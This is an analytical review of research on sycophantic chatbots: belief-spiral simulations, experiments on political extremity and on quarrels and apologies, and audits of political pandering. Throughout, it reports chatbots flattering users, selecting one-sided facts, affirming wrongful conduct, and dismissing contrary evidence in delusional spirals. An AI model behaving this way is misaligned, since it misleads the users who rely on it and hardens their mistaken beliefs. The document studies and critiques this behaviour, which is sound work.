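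The user starts out 50 per cent sure of the falsehood and talks with the chatbot for 100 rounds. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 such conversations for each of eleven sycophancy rates from 0 to 1, and counted a "catastrophic" spiral whenever a user became at least 99 per cent sure of the falsehood. With these settings, each report shifts the odds by a factor of 1.5, so a user reaches 99 per cent once she has heard twelve more reports for the falsehood than for the truth.

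With an impartial chatbot, such a spiral requires a long run of misleading facts, and the simulation's settings imply a chance below 1 per cent. A sycophancy rate of 0.1 produces significantly more spirals. Half of all users end up sure of the falsehood at a rate of 1, because no real evidence reaches them and their first stated opinion determines the outcome. *The Sycophancy Externality* (Konigsberg, 2026) repeated the simulation with 50 rounds and found spirals in 44.5 per cent of conversations at a rate of 0.8 and in 50.6 per cent at a rate of 1.

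The spirals come from feedback, because a user who leans towards the falsehood voices it more often and the chatbot then supports it more often. At a sycophancy rate of 0.5, someone almost sure of the falsehood hears support for it in 70 per cent of replies, although the facts favour the truth by 60 to 40, while someone almost sure of the truth hears support for it in 80 per cent. Chance differences in the early rounds therefore led some simulated users to become sure of the truth quickly and others to become sure of the falsehood just as quickly, although they all began with identical beliefs.

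Chandra and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that made up reports at random, regardless of the user's opinion, to separate the effect of flattery from that of inaccuracy. This chatbot also caused spirals, but fewer than the flattering one at every rate above zero.

How far this applies to current models depends partly on their true sycophancy rate. Chandra and colleagues suggest a rough estimate of 50 to 70 per cent, based on the study by Aaron Fanous and colleagues. That may be too high, because the study's overall rate includes useful corrections. Batista and Griffiths report that chatbots in the study gave way in 58.2 per cent of cases but went from a correct answer to an incorrect one in only 14.7 per cent. The lower figure isn't quite right either, since a sycophantic chatbot also agrees with users who are right. The choice of figure matters a good deal because, with these settings,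 a user who is sure of the falsehood tends to drift back towards the truth if the rate is below about one in six, and tends to stay sure of it if the rate is higher.

### True facts and forewarned users

The "factual" sycophant, which cannot invent evidence and only selects among true facts, caused fewer spirals than the chatbot that could invent it. Even at a sycophancy rate of 0.1, however, it still caused significantly more than the impartial chatbot.

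The truth gives only partial protection when the chatbot has two facts to choose from in each round. Both facts point towards the truth in 36 per cent of rounds. In the other 64 per cent, at least one fact is misleading, and a chatbot that always flatters reports it to a user who leans the wrong way. A user who leans the right way gets a fact that supports her view in 84 per cent of rounds. The truth still has an advantage, but both users mostly hear what they already think. With more facts to choose from, the chatbot would be able to support either user's view in nearly every round.

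The other remedy is to tell people that chatbots can be sycophantic. Chandra and colleagues simulated an informed user who knows exactly how a sycophantic chatbot picks its replies, but not how often it flatters her. In each round she revises her estimate of the sycophancy rate along with her belief about the question. If the chatbot nearly always flatters her, she notices, stops trusting it and stays close to 50 per cent, so she avoids the falsehood but doesn't learn the truth. Flattery is harder to detect when it happens about half the time or less, and at rates from 0.1 to 0.5 informed users spiralled significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot. A sycophantic chatbot limited to true facts misled informed users more often than one that could make facts up, probably because selective use of facts is harder to detect than invention.

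The size of the effect suggests that awareness does protect people, although news coverage has presented this result as proof that it does not. As the trade publication PPC Land points out, the chart for informed users goes up to only 1.5 per cent, while the one for unsuspecting users goes up to 60. In Konigsberg's version, fewer than 0.2 per cent of informed users spiralled at any sycophancy rate. Chandra and colleagues respond that a tenth of a per cent of a billion users is still a million people. This is a good reason to worry about individuals, but a change in so few people would barely affect the beliefs of a society. In these models, beliefs harden on a large scale only if most users take the chatbot's reports at face value.

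### How real users differ from the simulated ones

People usually consider an adviser's motives when they take advice. *Under the Influence* (2026) cites research in which people did this much as an ideal Bayesian would, though they missed some manipulation by speakers who anticipated how listeners would reason. If users were as cautious with chatbots, they would be closer to the informed user than to the unsuspecting one.

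An experiment with real warnings casts doubt on this. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss one of their own quarrels with a chatbot instructed to treat the user's actions as justified. Some saw a banner throughout the conversation that read in part, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The warning lowered their moral trust in the chatbot by 0.18 standard deviations. The estimated drop in their belief that they had been in the right was 0.08 standard deviations, which is not distinguishable from zero, and the warning did not reliably make them more willing to repair the relationship.

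The experiment doesn't rule out a modest benefit. The margin of error includes a reduction of 0.19 standard deviations in people's belief that they were right, and the researchers had set 0.15 as the smallest effect they cared about. The test also differs from the simulation in ways that make a warning less useful. The participants had eight exchanges to notice a pattern, while the simulation's informed user had a hundred and knew the chatbot's exact strategy. The participants were also discussing their own conduct, so the chatbot offered a judgment rather than a series of facts they could discount. The labels did not change how understood and cared for people felt, so the chatbot's influence may have worked through those feelings, which a Bayesian model doesn't include.

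Some people notice sycophancy and carry on anyway. Torres came to suspect that his chatbot was flattering him but continued to spiral. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined online discussions of ChatGPT. About 9 per cent of them voiced serious concern about sycophancy, but other users welcomed it, and some compared it to a legitimate technique in therapy.

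Both theories also assume that users keep telling the chatbot what they believe. Many people just ask questions, which give a chatbot less to agree with. *Ask Don't Tell*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that the phrasing of a user's message affects how sycophantic a model's reply is. A population that mostly asked neutral questions would hear less of its own opinion back than the simulations assume.

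Real people also don't update their beliefs as Bayes' rule requires, which could make the effect stronger or weaker than in the simulation. If residents responded to welcome and unwelcome reports as unevenly as the participants in Seth Hill's experiment did, a resident who had become sure of A would need seven contrary reports in a row, instead of four, to think A less likely than not. But people may recognize that the tenth argument for their view is a version of the first, while the simulated user counts every report as new evidence.

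There is therefore reason to be cautious about Chandra and colleagues' claim that their ideal reasoner sets an upper limit on how well people can resist. She makes the best use of the information she believes she has, but she can still be easy to mislead. A person who pays little attention to chatbots, or who soon forgets most of a conversation, reasons worse than she does but is much less likely to spiral. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that someone who starts out fairly sure of the truth is also much less likely to spiral. Their result still shows that careful reasoning does not protect someone who mistakes selected evidence for a fair sample.

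The simulated user also hears only from the chatbot. *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026) identifies this limitation in existing models of spiralling, and models with social ties are attempts to remove it. The chatbot in the simulation never changes either. The same paper describes a variant by Gallacher in which the chatbot becomes more sycophantic as the user becomes more satisfied, and spirals develop faster.

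Finally, real chatbots do more than supply evidence. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined conversations in which delusional spirals had occurred. In 37.5 per cent of their messages, the chatbots told users that they or their ideas had grand significance, and when users encountered evidence against their beliefs, the chatbots sometimes dismissed it. A user in the simulation can always recover if enough true reports reach them. But a chatbot that persuades people to dismiss contrary evidence weakens their response to that evidence, which is closer to hardening in the strict sense than anything in the two models.

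## Experiments in which agreeable chatbots hardened people's views

Simulated users believe whatever a chatbot's reports imply. Researchers have tested real people by randomly assigning them to chatbots that agree or disagree with them, then comparing their views. The two largest projects concern political issues and private quarrels. In both, people whose chatbot agreed with them ended up more convinced they were right than people whose chatbot disagreed. It is less clear how much of the difference the agreement caused. Neither project measured how people respond to new evidence afterwards, so neither tested hardening in the strict sense.

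### A conversation about guns or about pets

The political experiments come from Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. They ran three, with 3,285 participants in all, four political topics and four language models. The first, on gun control, had 1,083 American participants. As Hedrih (2026) explains in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, participants rated how far they agreed with gun control and how certain they were, had a short conversation with a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-4o, and then gave both ratings again. The researchers divided them into four groups:

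- The agreeable chatbot had instructions to validate and affirm the participant's perspective.
- The challenging chatbot had instructions to question the participant's beliefs and open them up to other perspectives.
- The ordinary chatbot discussed gun control with no instructions from the researchers.
- In the control group, the chatbot talked about owning dogs and cats.

People may answer differently the second time merely because they have answered before or have just spent time typing to a machine. The control group, which chatted about pets instead of guns, makes it possible to separate these effects from the effect of the conversation about guns. The second experiment repeated the design with 1,019 people, a newer model (GPT-5) and three other topics: abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

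According to Iyer, talking to the agreeable chatbot made people's opinions 2.68 percentage points more extreme and made people 4.04 points more certain of them. The challenging chatbot made opinions 2.28 points less extreme compared with the control group.

These changes are small, but they followed a single brief conversation. If supporters and opponents of gun control each became 2.68 points more extreme, the gap between them would widen by about 5.4 points.

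The ordinary chatbot did not significantly increase extremity, although the researchers had expected it to. Iyer takes this to mean that GPT-4o did not behave like a sycophantic chatbot under these conditions. The result does not show that the ordinary chatbot had no effect. Each of the four groups had about 270 people, and a simple comparison of two groups that size will often miss a difference smaller than a quarter of a standard deviation, although taking people's earlier ratings into account makes the comparison more sensitive. The study could well have missed an effect half as large as the agreeable chatbot's. Still, the result gives no support to the third premise of the argument, that chatbots, as companies supply them, harden people's views.

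It also contrasts with Batista and Griffiths's number game, where the ordinary chatbot behaved much like one told to confirm people's guesses. This may be because companies take care to make their models even-handed about guns and abortion but have no reason to do so for guesses about even numbers. If so, an ordinary chatbot may be least likely to behave like an agreeable one on the most heated political questions.

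Accounts of the challenging chatbot's effect differ. Futurism, a technology news site, reported that the chatbot lowered neither extremity nor certainty compared with the control group. Rathje and colleagues state in their abstract that challenging chatbots lowered both. Iyer's account from October 2025 includes the drop of 2.28 points, so the reduction was not a late addition to the paper. PsyPost, which Futurism credits with drawing attention to the study, also reports that challenging chatbots lowered both. The accounts could be compatible if the effect appeared in only some of the experiments, but most of the reports support a reduction.

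Talking to agreeable chatbots also made participants more likely to rate themselves as better than average on desirable traits, which according to Futurism included intelligence, morality, empathy, kindness, insight and being informed. Those who had talked to a challenging chatbot gave themselves lower ratings. Futurism calls this compelling evidence that AI leads users into the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which the least competent people are the most confident. The self-ratings don't establish that, because showing that effect would require comparing each person's confidence with their ability.

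A higher opinion of oneself could still matter for the argument about society, because someone who believes she is better informed than most people has a reason to give their disagreement less weight. The ratings don't show whether the people whose self-ratings rose went on to do this.

### One-sided facts and enjoyable validation

An agreeable chatbot tells users that they are right and supplies facts that support them. Rathje and colleagues separated these two behaviors in their third experiment, with 1,183 people. Some of the agreeable chatbots gave facts about the topic, while others only validated the participant. Likewise, some of the challenging chatbots argued from facts, while others only disagreed. The researchers used GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini to check that the results did not depend on one company's product.

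When the chatbots gave facts, people who talked to an agreeable one ended up with more extreme opinions than people who talked to a challenging one. Iyer reports no difference when the chatbots gave no facts. Rathje and colleagues conclude that the effects on extremity and certainty came from one-sided facts, while people's enjoyment of the conversation came from validation.

This fits the account by Batista and Griffiths, in which selected examples mislead people and praise matters little. It also suggests that making chatbots less gushing would not solve the problem. A chatbot that gave no compliments but selected facts in the same way would be less fun to use, and perhaps seem more serious, but on this evidence it would push opinions toward the extremes about as much as before.

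The experiment compared agreeable chatbots with challenging ones, so it does not show how much of the difference came from supportive facts making opinions more extreme and how much from opposing facts moderating them. Validation without facts could also still have a small effect, even though the experiment did not find one, because dividing 1,183 people among at least four kinds of chatbot left fewer than 300 for each.

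Despite this result, the participants may have reasoned well and been mistaken only about how the chatbot chose its facts, as in the analysis by Batista and Griffiths.

People seem to be poor at spotting bias in a chatbot that agrees with them. Participants saw the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased, though the researchers had instructed both to take a side. Futurism reports the same pattern for the chatbots that gave facts. Participants apparently judged bias partly by whether the chatbot agreed with them. In simulations by Chandra and colleagues, informed users mostly escaped spirals because they looked for signs of flattery, but a person who mistakes agreement for fairness would not look for those signs.

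### How often chatbots take the user's side

The research on quarrels began with undergraduates' accounts of chatbot use. Myra Cheng, a computer scientist at Stanford University, told KIOS in *AI's a suck up* (2026) that the students had described their peers using chatbots for relationship advice and to draft break-up texts. Some said the chatbot quickly took their side. Cheng and her colleagues studied how often this happens and how it affects people, and published their results in *Science* in March 2026.

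The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* describes the three sets of messages that the team gave to 11 language models, among them versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama:

| Messages | Number | How often the models affirmed the user's action |
|---|---|---|
| General requests for advice | 3,027 | 48 "percent" more than humans did |
| Posts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 51% |
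| Descriptions of potentially harmful actions, such as lying or forging a signature | 6,560 | 47% |

In one of the Reddit posts, someone asked whether it was wrong to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human answer was that the lack of bins meant visitors were expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up commendable and the lack of bins unfortunate. Another user described making someone wait on a video call for 30 minutes because he wanted to see them suffer. Cheng told KIOS that the models' answers were divided, with some suggesting that he was merely setting a boundary.

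The main finding is that models affirmed users "49%" more often than humans did, and press reports have mostly taken this as a relative increase. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, for example, states that a model is 49 per cent more likely than a human to affirm the user's point of view. Humans affirmed the user in 39 per cent of the general requests for advice, so a relative increase of 49 per cent would put the models at about 58 per cent.

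The figure almost certainly means percentage points. In a chart that The Decoder reproduces, the least affirming model is 38 points above the human rate of 39 per cent and the most affirming is 55 points above it, which puts them at 77 and 94 per cent. The average is 48 points above the human rate, or 87 per cent, which is more than twice as high. The 51 for the Reddit posts can't be a relative increase, because the team chose posts where the human verdict had gone against the writer, so the human rate was zero. The average of 48, 51 and 47 rounds to 49, which may be where the headline figure comes from. The usual wording therefore makes the models sound much less sycophantic than the team found them to be.

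The Reddit figure does not by itself show that the models lean towards the user. Readers had judged every writer in that set to be in the wrong, so a model could only err in the writer's favour. Even a model that chose at random between affirming and condemning would affirm 50 per cent of them. To show a lean, one would also want to know how often the same models condemn writers whom readers had cleared. The general requests for advice are better evidence, because humans affirmed some of those users and not others, and all 11 models affirmed far more of them than humans did.

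The human answers came from crowds of strangers, who have no friendship to protect. Someone with a grievance might otherwise have asked a friend, and friends tend to take sides too. At least for conduct, these results support the first premise, that chatbots validate people more than the merits warrant. But they do not show that chatbots validate people more than whoever they would otherwise have asked.

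### Apologies after a quarrel

The team then tested what such validation does, in three experiments with 2,405 people. (An earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues' *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), reported two experiments with 1,604 people, and some articles still give that number.)

In two of the experiments, participants read about a quarrel and imagined being one of the people in it. The researchers used quarrels in which human readers had judged that person to be in the wrong but GPT-4o had not. Some participants then read a reply that affirmed the person's actions, and others read a reply that sided with the human consensus.

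In the third experiment, the team asked 800 people to recall a real conflict in which they might have been at fault, such as a misunderstanding with a friend or a former partner, and to discuss it with a chatbot over eight rounds. One version of the chatbot affirmed what the user had done and the other did not. Cheng and colleagues checked that the affirming version endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do.

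In both the imagined and the real quarrels, people who received affirmation rated themselves as more in the right. They were also less willing to apologize or try to resolve the conflict, by up to 28 per cent according to The Decoder. These effects were the same whether the reply was warm or machine-like. Telling people that the reply came from an AI did not reduce them either, much as Ibrahim and colleagues later found for warning labels.

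Nobody can say which of the 800 people were at fault, since the researchers heard only one side of each quarrel. Random assignment partly makes up for this. The two groups should have been equally in the right on average, so a difference in how right they felt must have come from the chatbots. At least one group was therefore too confident or not confident enough on average, but the comparison can't show which. People told they had behaved badly may have become too hard on themselves.

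One possible reason for the effect, Iyer notes, is that the affirming replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. This omission resembles the one-sided facts in the political experiments. A chatbot has no independent information about a quarrel, but it can remind the user, for example, that a friend who left early may have been ill. If it doesn't, the user is left with only her own version of events.

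The findings about quarrels are also less relevant to a society's beliefs than those about gun control. Two people who each feel wronged may stop speaking, which is harmful, but their opinions on public matters need not change. The quarrel findings do show that validation can affect what people intend to do as well as what they say they think.

### What the comparison groups allow

The measured effect of a chatbot's agreement depends on what it is compared with. In Song and colleagues' *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), participants discussed an issue with a chatbot that reinforced their opinion, opposed it or took a balanced position. Opinions shifted for 33 per cent of participants with the reinforcing chatbot, 31 per cent with the balanced one and 59 per cent with the opposing one.

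Had Song and colleagues used only the reinforcing and opposing chatbots, they would have found a difference of 26 percentage points, and a reader might have concluded that agreement stops people from changing their minds. But opinions shifted about as often after reinforcement as after a balanced discussion. Most of the difference came from opposition, which changed people's minds more often. (Some of the people who shifted after reinforcement may have moved further in the direction they already leaned, so the equal shares don't show that reinforcement had no effect.)

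In the political experiments, if the 2.68-point rise and the 2.28-point fall in extremity are both relative to the conversation about pets, agreeable and challenging chatbots differ by 4.96 points. Nearly half of that difference comes from the challenging chatbot. An experiment without the control group would have shown an effect almost twice as large as the one agreement produced.

| Experiment | Groups | What a difference between them measures |
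|---|---|---|
| Rathje and colleagues, first two experiments | Agreeable, challenging, ordinary, and a chat about pets | The effect of each kind of political conversation relative to no political conversation |
| Rathje and colleagues, third experiment | Agreeable and challenging, each with and without facts | How much facts contribute to the difference between agreement and challenge |
| Cheng and colleagues, imagined quarrels | A reply backing the user, and a reply siding with human readers | The effect of validation relative to hearing that one was wrong |
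| Cheng and colleagues, real quarrels | An affirming and a non-affirming chatbot | The effect of more validation relative to less |
| Song and colleagues | Reinforcing, balanced and opposing | The effect of agreement relative to balance or to opposition |

Song and colleagues' results reveal a weakness in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. Someone who broods over a quarrel alone may already be sure she was right. The affirming chatbot might then have left her view unchanged, while the other chatbot persuaded her to reconsider. In that case the harm would be a missed chance to reconsider, which may well be worth worrying about but would not make people more stubborn than they were before chatbots existed.

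On the other hand, the affirming chatbot in the quarrel experiment endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models do, whereas the agreeable chatbot in the gun-control experiment had more effect on how extreme people's views were than the ordinary GPT-4o did. An ordinary chatbot may therefore behave much like an agreeable one when someone describes a quarrel, but much less so when someone asks about gun control. This is a guess based on two projects with different measures, but it would explain why the same products look alarming in one and fairly harmless in the other.

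Even with a control group, the political experiments don't settle the third premise, because the control group discussed cats with the chatbot. People who don't discuss abortion with a chatbot would rarely discuss cats with it instead, and whatever they would do may move their opinions toward the extremes by more than 2.68 points. An experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann comes closer to the comparison needed to test the premise, because some participants made decisions without any chatbot.

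### Surer people and people who resist evidence

Rathje and colleagues asked people how certain they were, and asking may itself change people's answers. In the experiments reported in *Rating our certainty*, people who had to rate their confidence after each judgment gave more extreme answers on subjective matters, such as which art they liked or whether they agreed with statements about society. But rating their confidence made their answers less extreme when they estimated the year an artist completed a painting.

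This is a problem for any study that only compares certainty before and after a conversation. It matters less where a control group answers the same questions, since the questions should affect every group. The questions would still distort the comparison if they had a stronger effect on people who had just heard one-sided arguments, for example by prompting them to go over those arguments again.

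A bigger limitation is that higher certainty does not imply a lower update ratio. People whose certainty rose by four points after talking to an agreeable chatbot might still respond fully to new evidence against their view, or might dismiss it.

None of these experiments tested which one happens. To find out, researchers would have to follow the conversation by showing every group the same evidence of known reliability, like the signals in Seth Hill's experiment. The number game that Batista and Griffiths ran doesn't answer the question, because its new evidence came from the chatbot itself.

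Willingness to apologize isn't a reliable measure of belief either. A person can apologize to save a friendship while still sure she did nothing wrong, or change her mind but be too embarrassed to apologize.

The second half of the experiment by Song and colleagues, in which participants then talked with another person, is perhaps the closest to a direct test. Disagreeable expressions were about equally common in all three groups, at 12 per cent after the reinforcing chatbot, 11 after the balanced one and 14 after the opposing one. Agreeable expressions were most common after the reinforcing chatbot, at 49 per cent, compared with 39 after the balanced one and 31 after the opposing one. If agreement from a chatbot had made people resistant to other views, one might have expected them to argue more.

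People who had just heard agreement were more agreeable themselves, which is the opposite of what we would expect if agreement simply hardened their views. But they may only have been imitating the chatbot's manner, since people often say "I see your point" just before repeating their own.

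## What ordinary chatbots do to people who start on opposite sides

Most people use chatbots that nobody has instructed to agree or disagree with them. The argument's third premise is that these ordinary chatbots harden people's views, compared with what people would otherwise do. Some researchers have examined this by auditing the replies that users with opposite views receive, and others by measuring such users' views after a conversation. Two audits from March 2026 seem to contradict each other. An experiment published two months later found that a chatbot brought the two sides closer together even though its replies favoured each user's side.

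### Two audits of political conversations

Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026), in *AI Pandering*, audited ChatGPT and xAI's Grok chatbot using simulated users. A language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek played five political characters, ranging from a right-wing populist to a left-wing anti-establishment activist, and played each in a confrontational, a curious and a sympathetic manner. The characters never stated their ideology outright. They argued about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety, and tried to win the chatbot over. A character ended the conversation with one code word if it judged that it had succeeded, and with another if it judged that it never would.

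*AI Pandering* reports that the chatbots moved towards the user's initial view in 60 to 90 per cent of conversations, and that they recommended different news sources to liberal and conservative characters. Grok also recommended books by conservative authors to the furthest-right character more than 90 per cent of the time, but to the furthest-left character less than 4 per cent. Such recommendations could matter for the fifth premise, that hardening survives contact with other sources, because they affect which other sources people read.

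After each conversation, the researchers asked the chatbot some factual questions, including whether many illegal immigrants had voted in the 2020 presidential election. ChatGPT answered with a plain "no" in about 60 to 70 per cent of conversations with the furthest-right character, compared with more than 85 per cent for the centrist and liberal ones. Otherwise it typically acknowledged "concerns" or "allegations" before explaining that investigations had found no evidence. When asked whether vaccines do more harm than good, ChatGPT answered "no" practically every time, whichever character it had been talking to. Its answers about the main cause of global warming didn't vary with the character's politics either.

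The figure of 60 to 90 per cent is hard to interpret. The simulated user judged whether the chatbot had come to agree, and some of the views the simulated users defended are easy to accept. The right-wing populist argued that individuals have a right to question official medical claims, and the mainstream liberal argued that medical professionals and regulators should determine vaccine safety. A chatbot can agree with both without contradicting itself, which it could not do with the two residents who disagreed about the high street. Bisbee and colleagues also describe their estimates as an upper limit, because the characters expressed their politics more clearly and consistently than most real people do.

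They did look for the same tendency in real conversations, using 7,674 political conversations from WildChat, a public collection. They scored the user's vocabulary and ChatGPT's from −1 (liberal terms, such as "undocumented worker") to +1 (conservative terms, such as "illegal immigrant"). When a user's score was one point higher, ChatGPT's was 0.32 points higher on average. Repeating a user's words is a much weaker form of agreement than endorsing their opinion, and the conversations used older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Still, the result suggests that chatbots adapt to real users, not only simulated ones.

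John Burn-Murdoch reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, published in the Financial Times on 28 March. He too simulated users, and according to Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) his evidence came from the Cooperative Election Study, an American survey. Every chatbot he tested nudged people away from the most extreme positions. Grok steered conversations towards the centre-right, and OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and DeepSeek towards the centre-left. On average, hardliners on both sides moved towards moderate positions closer to those of experts, even when the chatbot knew the user's politics. The chatbots almost never agreed that elections had been rigged or that vaccines cause autism, which fits the answers about vaccines in *AI Pandering*.

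James Rosen-Birch, an organisational scientist writing in UnHerd (2026), objected to the method. Burn-Murdoch estimated a user's opinion after a conversation as a weighted average of the simulated user's starting opinion (80 per cent) and the chatbot's reply (20 per cent). He justified the weights by citing a study of persuasion, but that study tested chatbots instructed to persuade people, and it does not imply that ordinary conversations move everyone a fifth of the way towards the chatbot's position. Rosen-Birch also doubts that a language model playing a person shows how a person would react. He complains too that Burn-Murdoch ignored sycophancy, but this seems wrong, since Burn-Murdoch wrote that the result holds after allowing for it.

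The averaging causes a more basic problem. If $u$ is the user's opinion and $r$ is the position of the chatbot's reply, the estimated new opinion is

$$0.8u + 0.2r = u + 0.2\,(r-u)$$

Under this formula, users always move towards the reply. A reply that matches a user's opinion leaves it unchanged, and two opposed users can move apart only if the replies they receive are further apart than they are. But in the gun-control experiment by Steve Rathje and colleagues, real people became slightly more extreme after talking to an agreeable chatbot, and nothing suggests that this required replies more extreme than the participants' own views. So Burn-Murdoch's analysis is evidence that chatbots' replies are more moderate than hardline users, but not that the replies make those users more moderate.

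### How replies can favour both sides and still be moderate

Both audits can be right, because Bisbee and colleagues compared the replies that different users received, while Burn-Murdoch compared each reply with the opinion of the user who received it.

Suppose one resident is at −2 and another at +2 on the scale of opinion about the high-street plan. The chatbot leans slightly in favour of the plan, by 0.3, and adds half of the user's own rating to that. (The numbers are invented.) Its reply to a user with opinion $u$ then has the position

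$$r(u) = 0.3 + 0.5u$$

| | Opponent | Supporter | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion before | −2 | +2 | 0 |
| Position of the reply | −0.7 | +1.3 | +0.3 |
| Opinion after, if residents move a fifth of the way to the reply | −1.74 | +1.86 | +0.06 |

The chatbot panders, since its two replies are 2 points apart, but each reply is closer to the middle than the resident who receives it. If the residents move towards their replies, the gap between the residents falls from 4 points to 3.6.

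An audit that averaged over these residents would find only the lean of 0.3, for the same reason that a poll of average opinion misses sycophancy. If the chatbot had no lean of its own, the audit would find no slant, even if the chatbot repeated every user's opinion back in full. To detect agreement with each user, an auditor has to compare the replies that users with different views receive.

Tests that give the chatbot no information about the user have the same limitation. In a Washington Post test described in The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 per cent of cases, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93 per cent. These figures describe a default lean, and a model could present both sides in such a test yet agree with every user who expressed a view. Even the default lean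 is hard to measure cleanly. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) argue in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* that when researchers give models standard political questionnaires, the models partly adapt their answers to the kind of person who seems to be asking.

Real chatbots appear both to lean politically and to adapt to the user. In *AI Pandering*, ChatGPT recommended liberal and centrist news outlets to users across much of the political spectrum, and Grok did the same with conservative outlets, but both adjusted their recommendations to the user. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) found that ChatGPT adapted its answers to a user's inferred politics, and that its answers to users it knew nothing about most resembled those it gave to left-leaning users.

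Chatbots also have little trouble working out a user's politics. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) tested this with simulated users who revealed their views over seven messages. Each system then placed the user on a scale from 0 to 10. On the three topics with five levels of ideology, every system placed the users correctly.

Only an experiment on people, not an audit of this kind, can show whether they move towards a chatbot's moderate reply or take its partial agreement as confirmation.

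### Thirty decisions, with and without a chatbot

Conlon and Schwardmann recruited 1,510 American adults and gave each of them ten decisions from a set of 30. They took the set from earlier research to avoid picking tasks that suited a particular answer. Participants decided, for example, how much of $3 to send to a stranger, how to divide money between a savings account and a stock fund, and how much of a winner's prize to transfer to the loser when the winner might just have been lucky. In another task, they said how far they would support a policy that raised household incomes by $5,000 but caused 10 per cent inflation. Most of the tasks involved real money.

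Participants first stated which way they were leaning. They then made three or four of their decisions under each of three conditions: without a chatbot, after talking to an ordinary one, and after talking to a more sycophantic one. Both chatbots ran on either GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 and were told to have a friendly conversation and keep replies short. The more sycophantic version had one extra instruction, to help participants "feel confident in the way they're leaning". A typical conversation lasted three minutes.

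The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic too. Conlon and Schwardmann had a language model list the considerations that came up in each conversation. Of those the chatbot raised, 62 per cent supported the participant's leaning. A given consideration was 29 percentage points more likely to come up if it supported the leaning than if it opposed it. Human raters who checked a sample of the conversations gave similar ratings.

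| | No chatbot | Ordinary chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considerations that supported the user's leaning | – | 62% | 77% |
| Gap between the two sides' final choices, in SD | 1.03 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

Without a chatbot, people who leaned in opposite directions made choices 1.03 standard deviations apart. The ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.22, or about a fifth, and both sides moved by similar amounts. The more sycophantic chatbot narrowed it by only 0.03, which is not distinguishable from zero (p = 0.34). So extra sycophancy removed nearly all of the convergence but did not push the two sides further apart than they were without a chatbot.

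The ordinary chatbot narrowed the estimated gap in 25 of the 30 tasks, significantly so at the 10 per cent level in ten of them. Chance alone would produce about three significant results in 30 tasks, counting both directions. The gap widened significantly at that level in only one task, in which participants said how much they would pay for two bags of coffee. The effect did not differ significantly between moral and other decisions, or between decisions with a correct answer and those without one.

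Part of the effect may be an artefact, however, because three of the tasks offered only two options. Someone leaning towards one option can only keep that preference or switch, so anything that makes choices more random will bring the two sides closer together. When Conlon and Schwardmann used participants' certainty about which option was better instead of these choices, the average narrowing fell from about 0.21 to 0.13. Randomness can't explain the whole result, because it would have made people less accurate on tasks with a correct answer, and they became more accurate.

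Of the 249 researchers who made predictions, 85 per cent correctly expected the chatbot to be sycophantic, and most of them inferred from this that it would drive people apart. Only six predicted both that the chatbot would bring people's choices closer together and that its sycophancy would work against this.

### How one-sided advice can bring people together

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that the chatbot raised considerations people had neglected, and that these were mostly considerations against their leaning. For example, a resident might support the plan for the high street because of the cleaner air, the safer crossings and the shoppers who will stop to look in windows. The chatbot raises those three points and two she hadn't thought of, that vans will have nowhere to unload and that disabled visitors will lose their parking. Although three of the five points support the plan, the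 only ones new to her count against it.

This explanation assumes that people, unlike the simulated users of Chandra and colleagues, don't treat a repeated argument as new evidence, and that the chatbot mentions the other side at all. In the experiment, the share of supporting considerations was a better predictor of how much people's choices converged than the chatbot's agreement was, and flattery was the weakest predictor. Rathje and colleagues similarly found that one-sided facts affected opinions, while validation mainly affected enjoyment.

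A line drawn through the results for the two chatbots would reach zero effect when about 80 per cent of considerations support the user, and beyond that a chatbot might start to push people apart. The more sycophantic chatbot, at 77 per cent, was already close to this threshold. However, two averages are a weak basis for estimating the threshold, which would probably differ between topics.

Two other explanations for the convergence fit the data less well. The more sycophantic chatbot produced less convergence, but it should have produced more if people had reconsidered their views because obvious flattery put them off. Convergence was also no greater in tasks where people took longer, which counts against the idea that the conversation simply gave them more time to think.

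### Surer and closer together

People's choices converged, but their confidence rose, both on tasks with a correct answer and on matters of preference. People can therefore become less polarized without becoming less entrenched. Suppose the two residents at −2 and +2 move to −1.6 and +1.6, and each becomes surer of the new position. A poll would show a narrower gap, but a traffic count published the next week may sway each of them less than it would have before.

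A smaller response to new evidence could also be justified if the conversation had taught people something. Only the update ratio would distinguish this from entrenchment, and Conlon and Schwardmann did not present any further evidence after the decisions, so we can learn almost nothing about entrenchment from their experiment.

The chatbot did not make the two sides more confident that their original leanings had been right (the estimated change was −0.05 standard deviations, p = 0.18). People seem instead to have become more confident in the choices they ended up with, which is reassuring. It is less reassuring that the more sycophantic chatbot raised certainty more than the ordinary one and reduced errors less, though the difference in errors was not always statistically significant. One would expect this pattern if the more sycophantic chatbot gave people reassurance in place of information.

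### Whether the chatbot was typical

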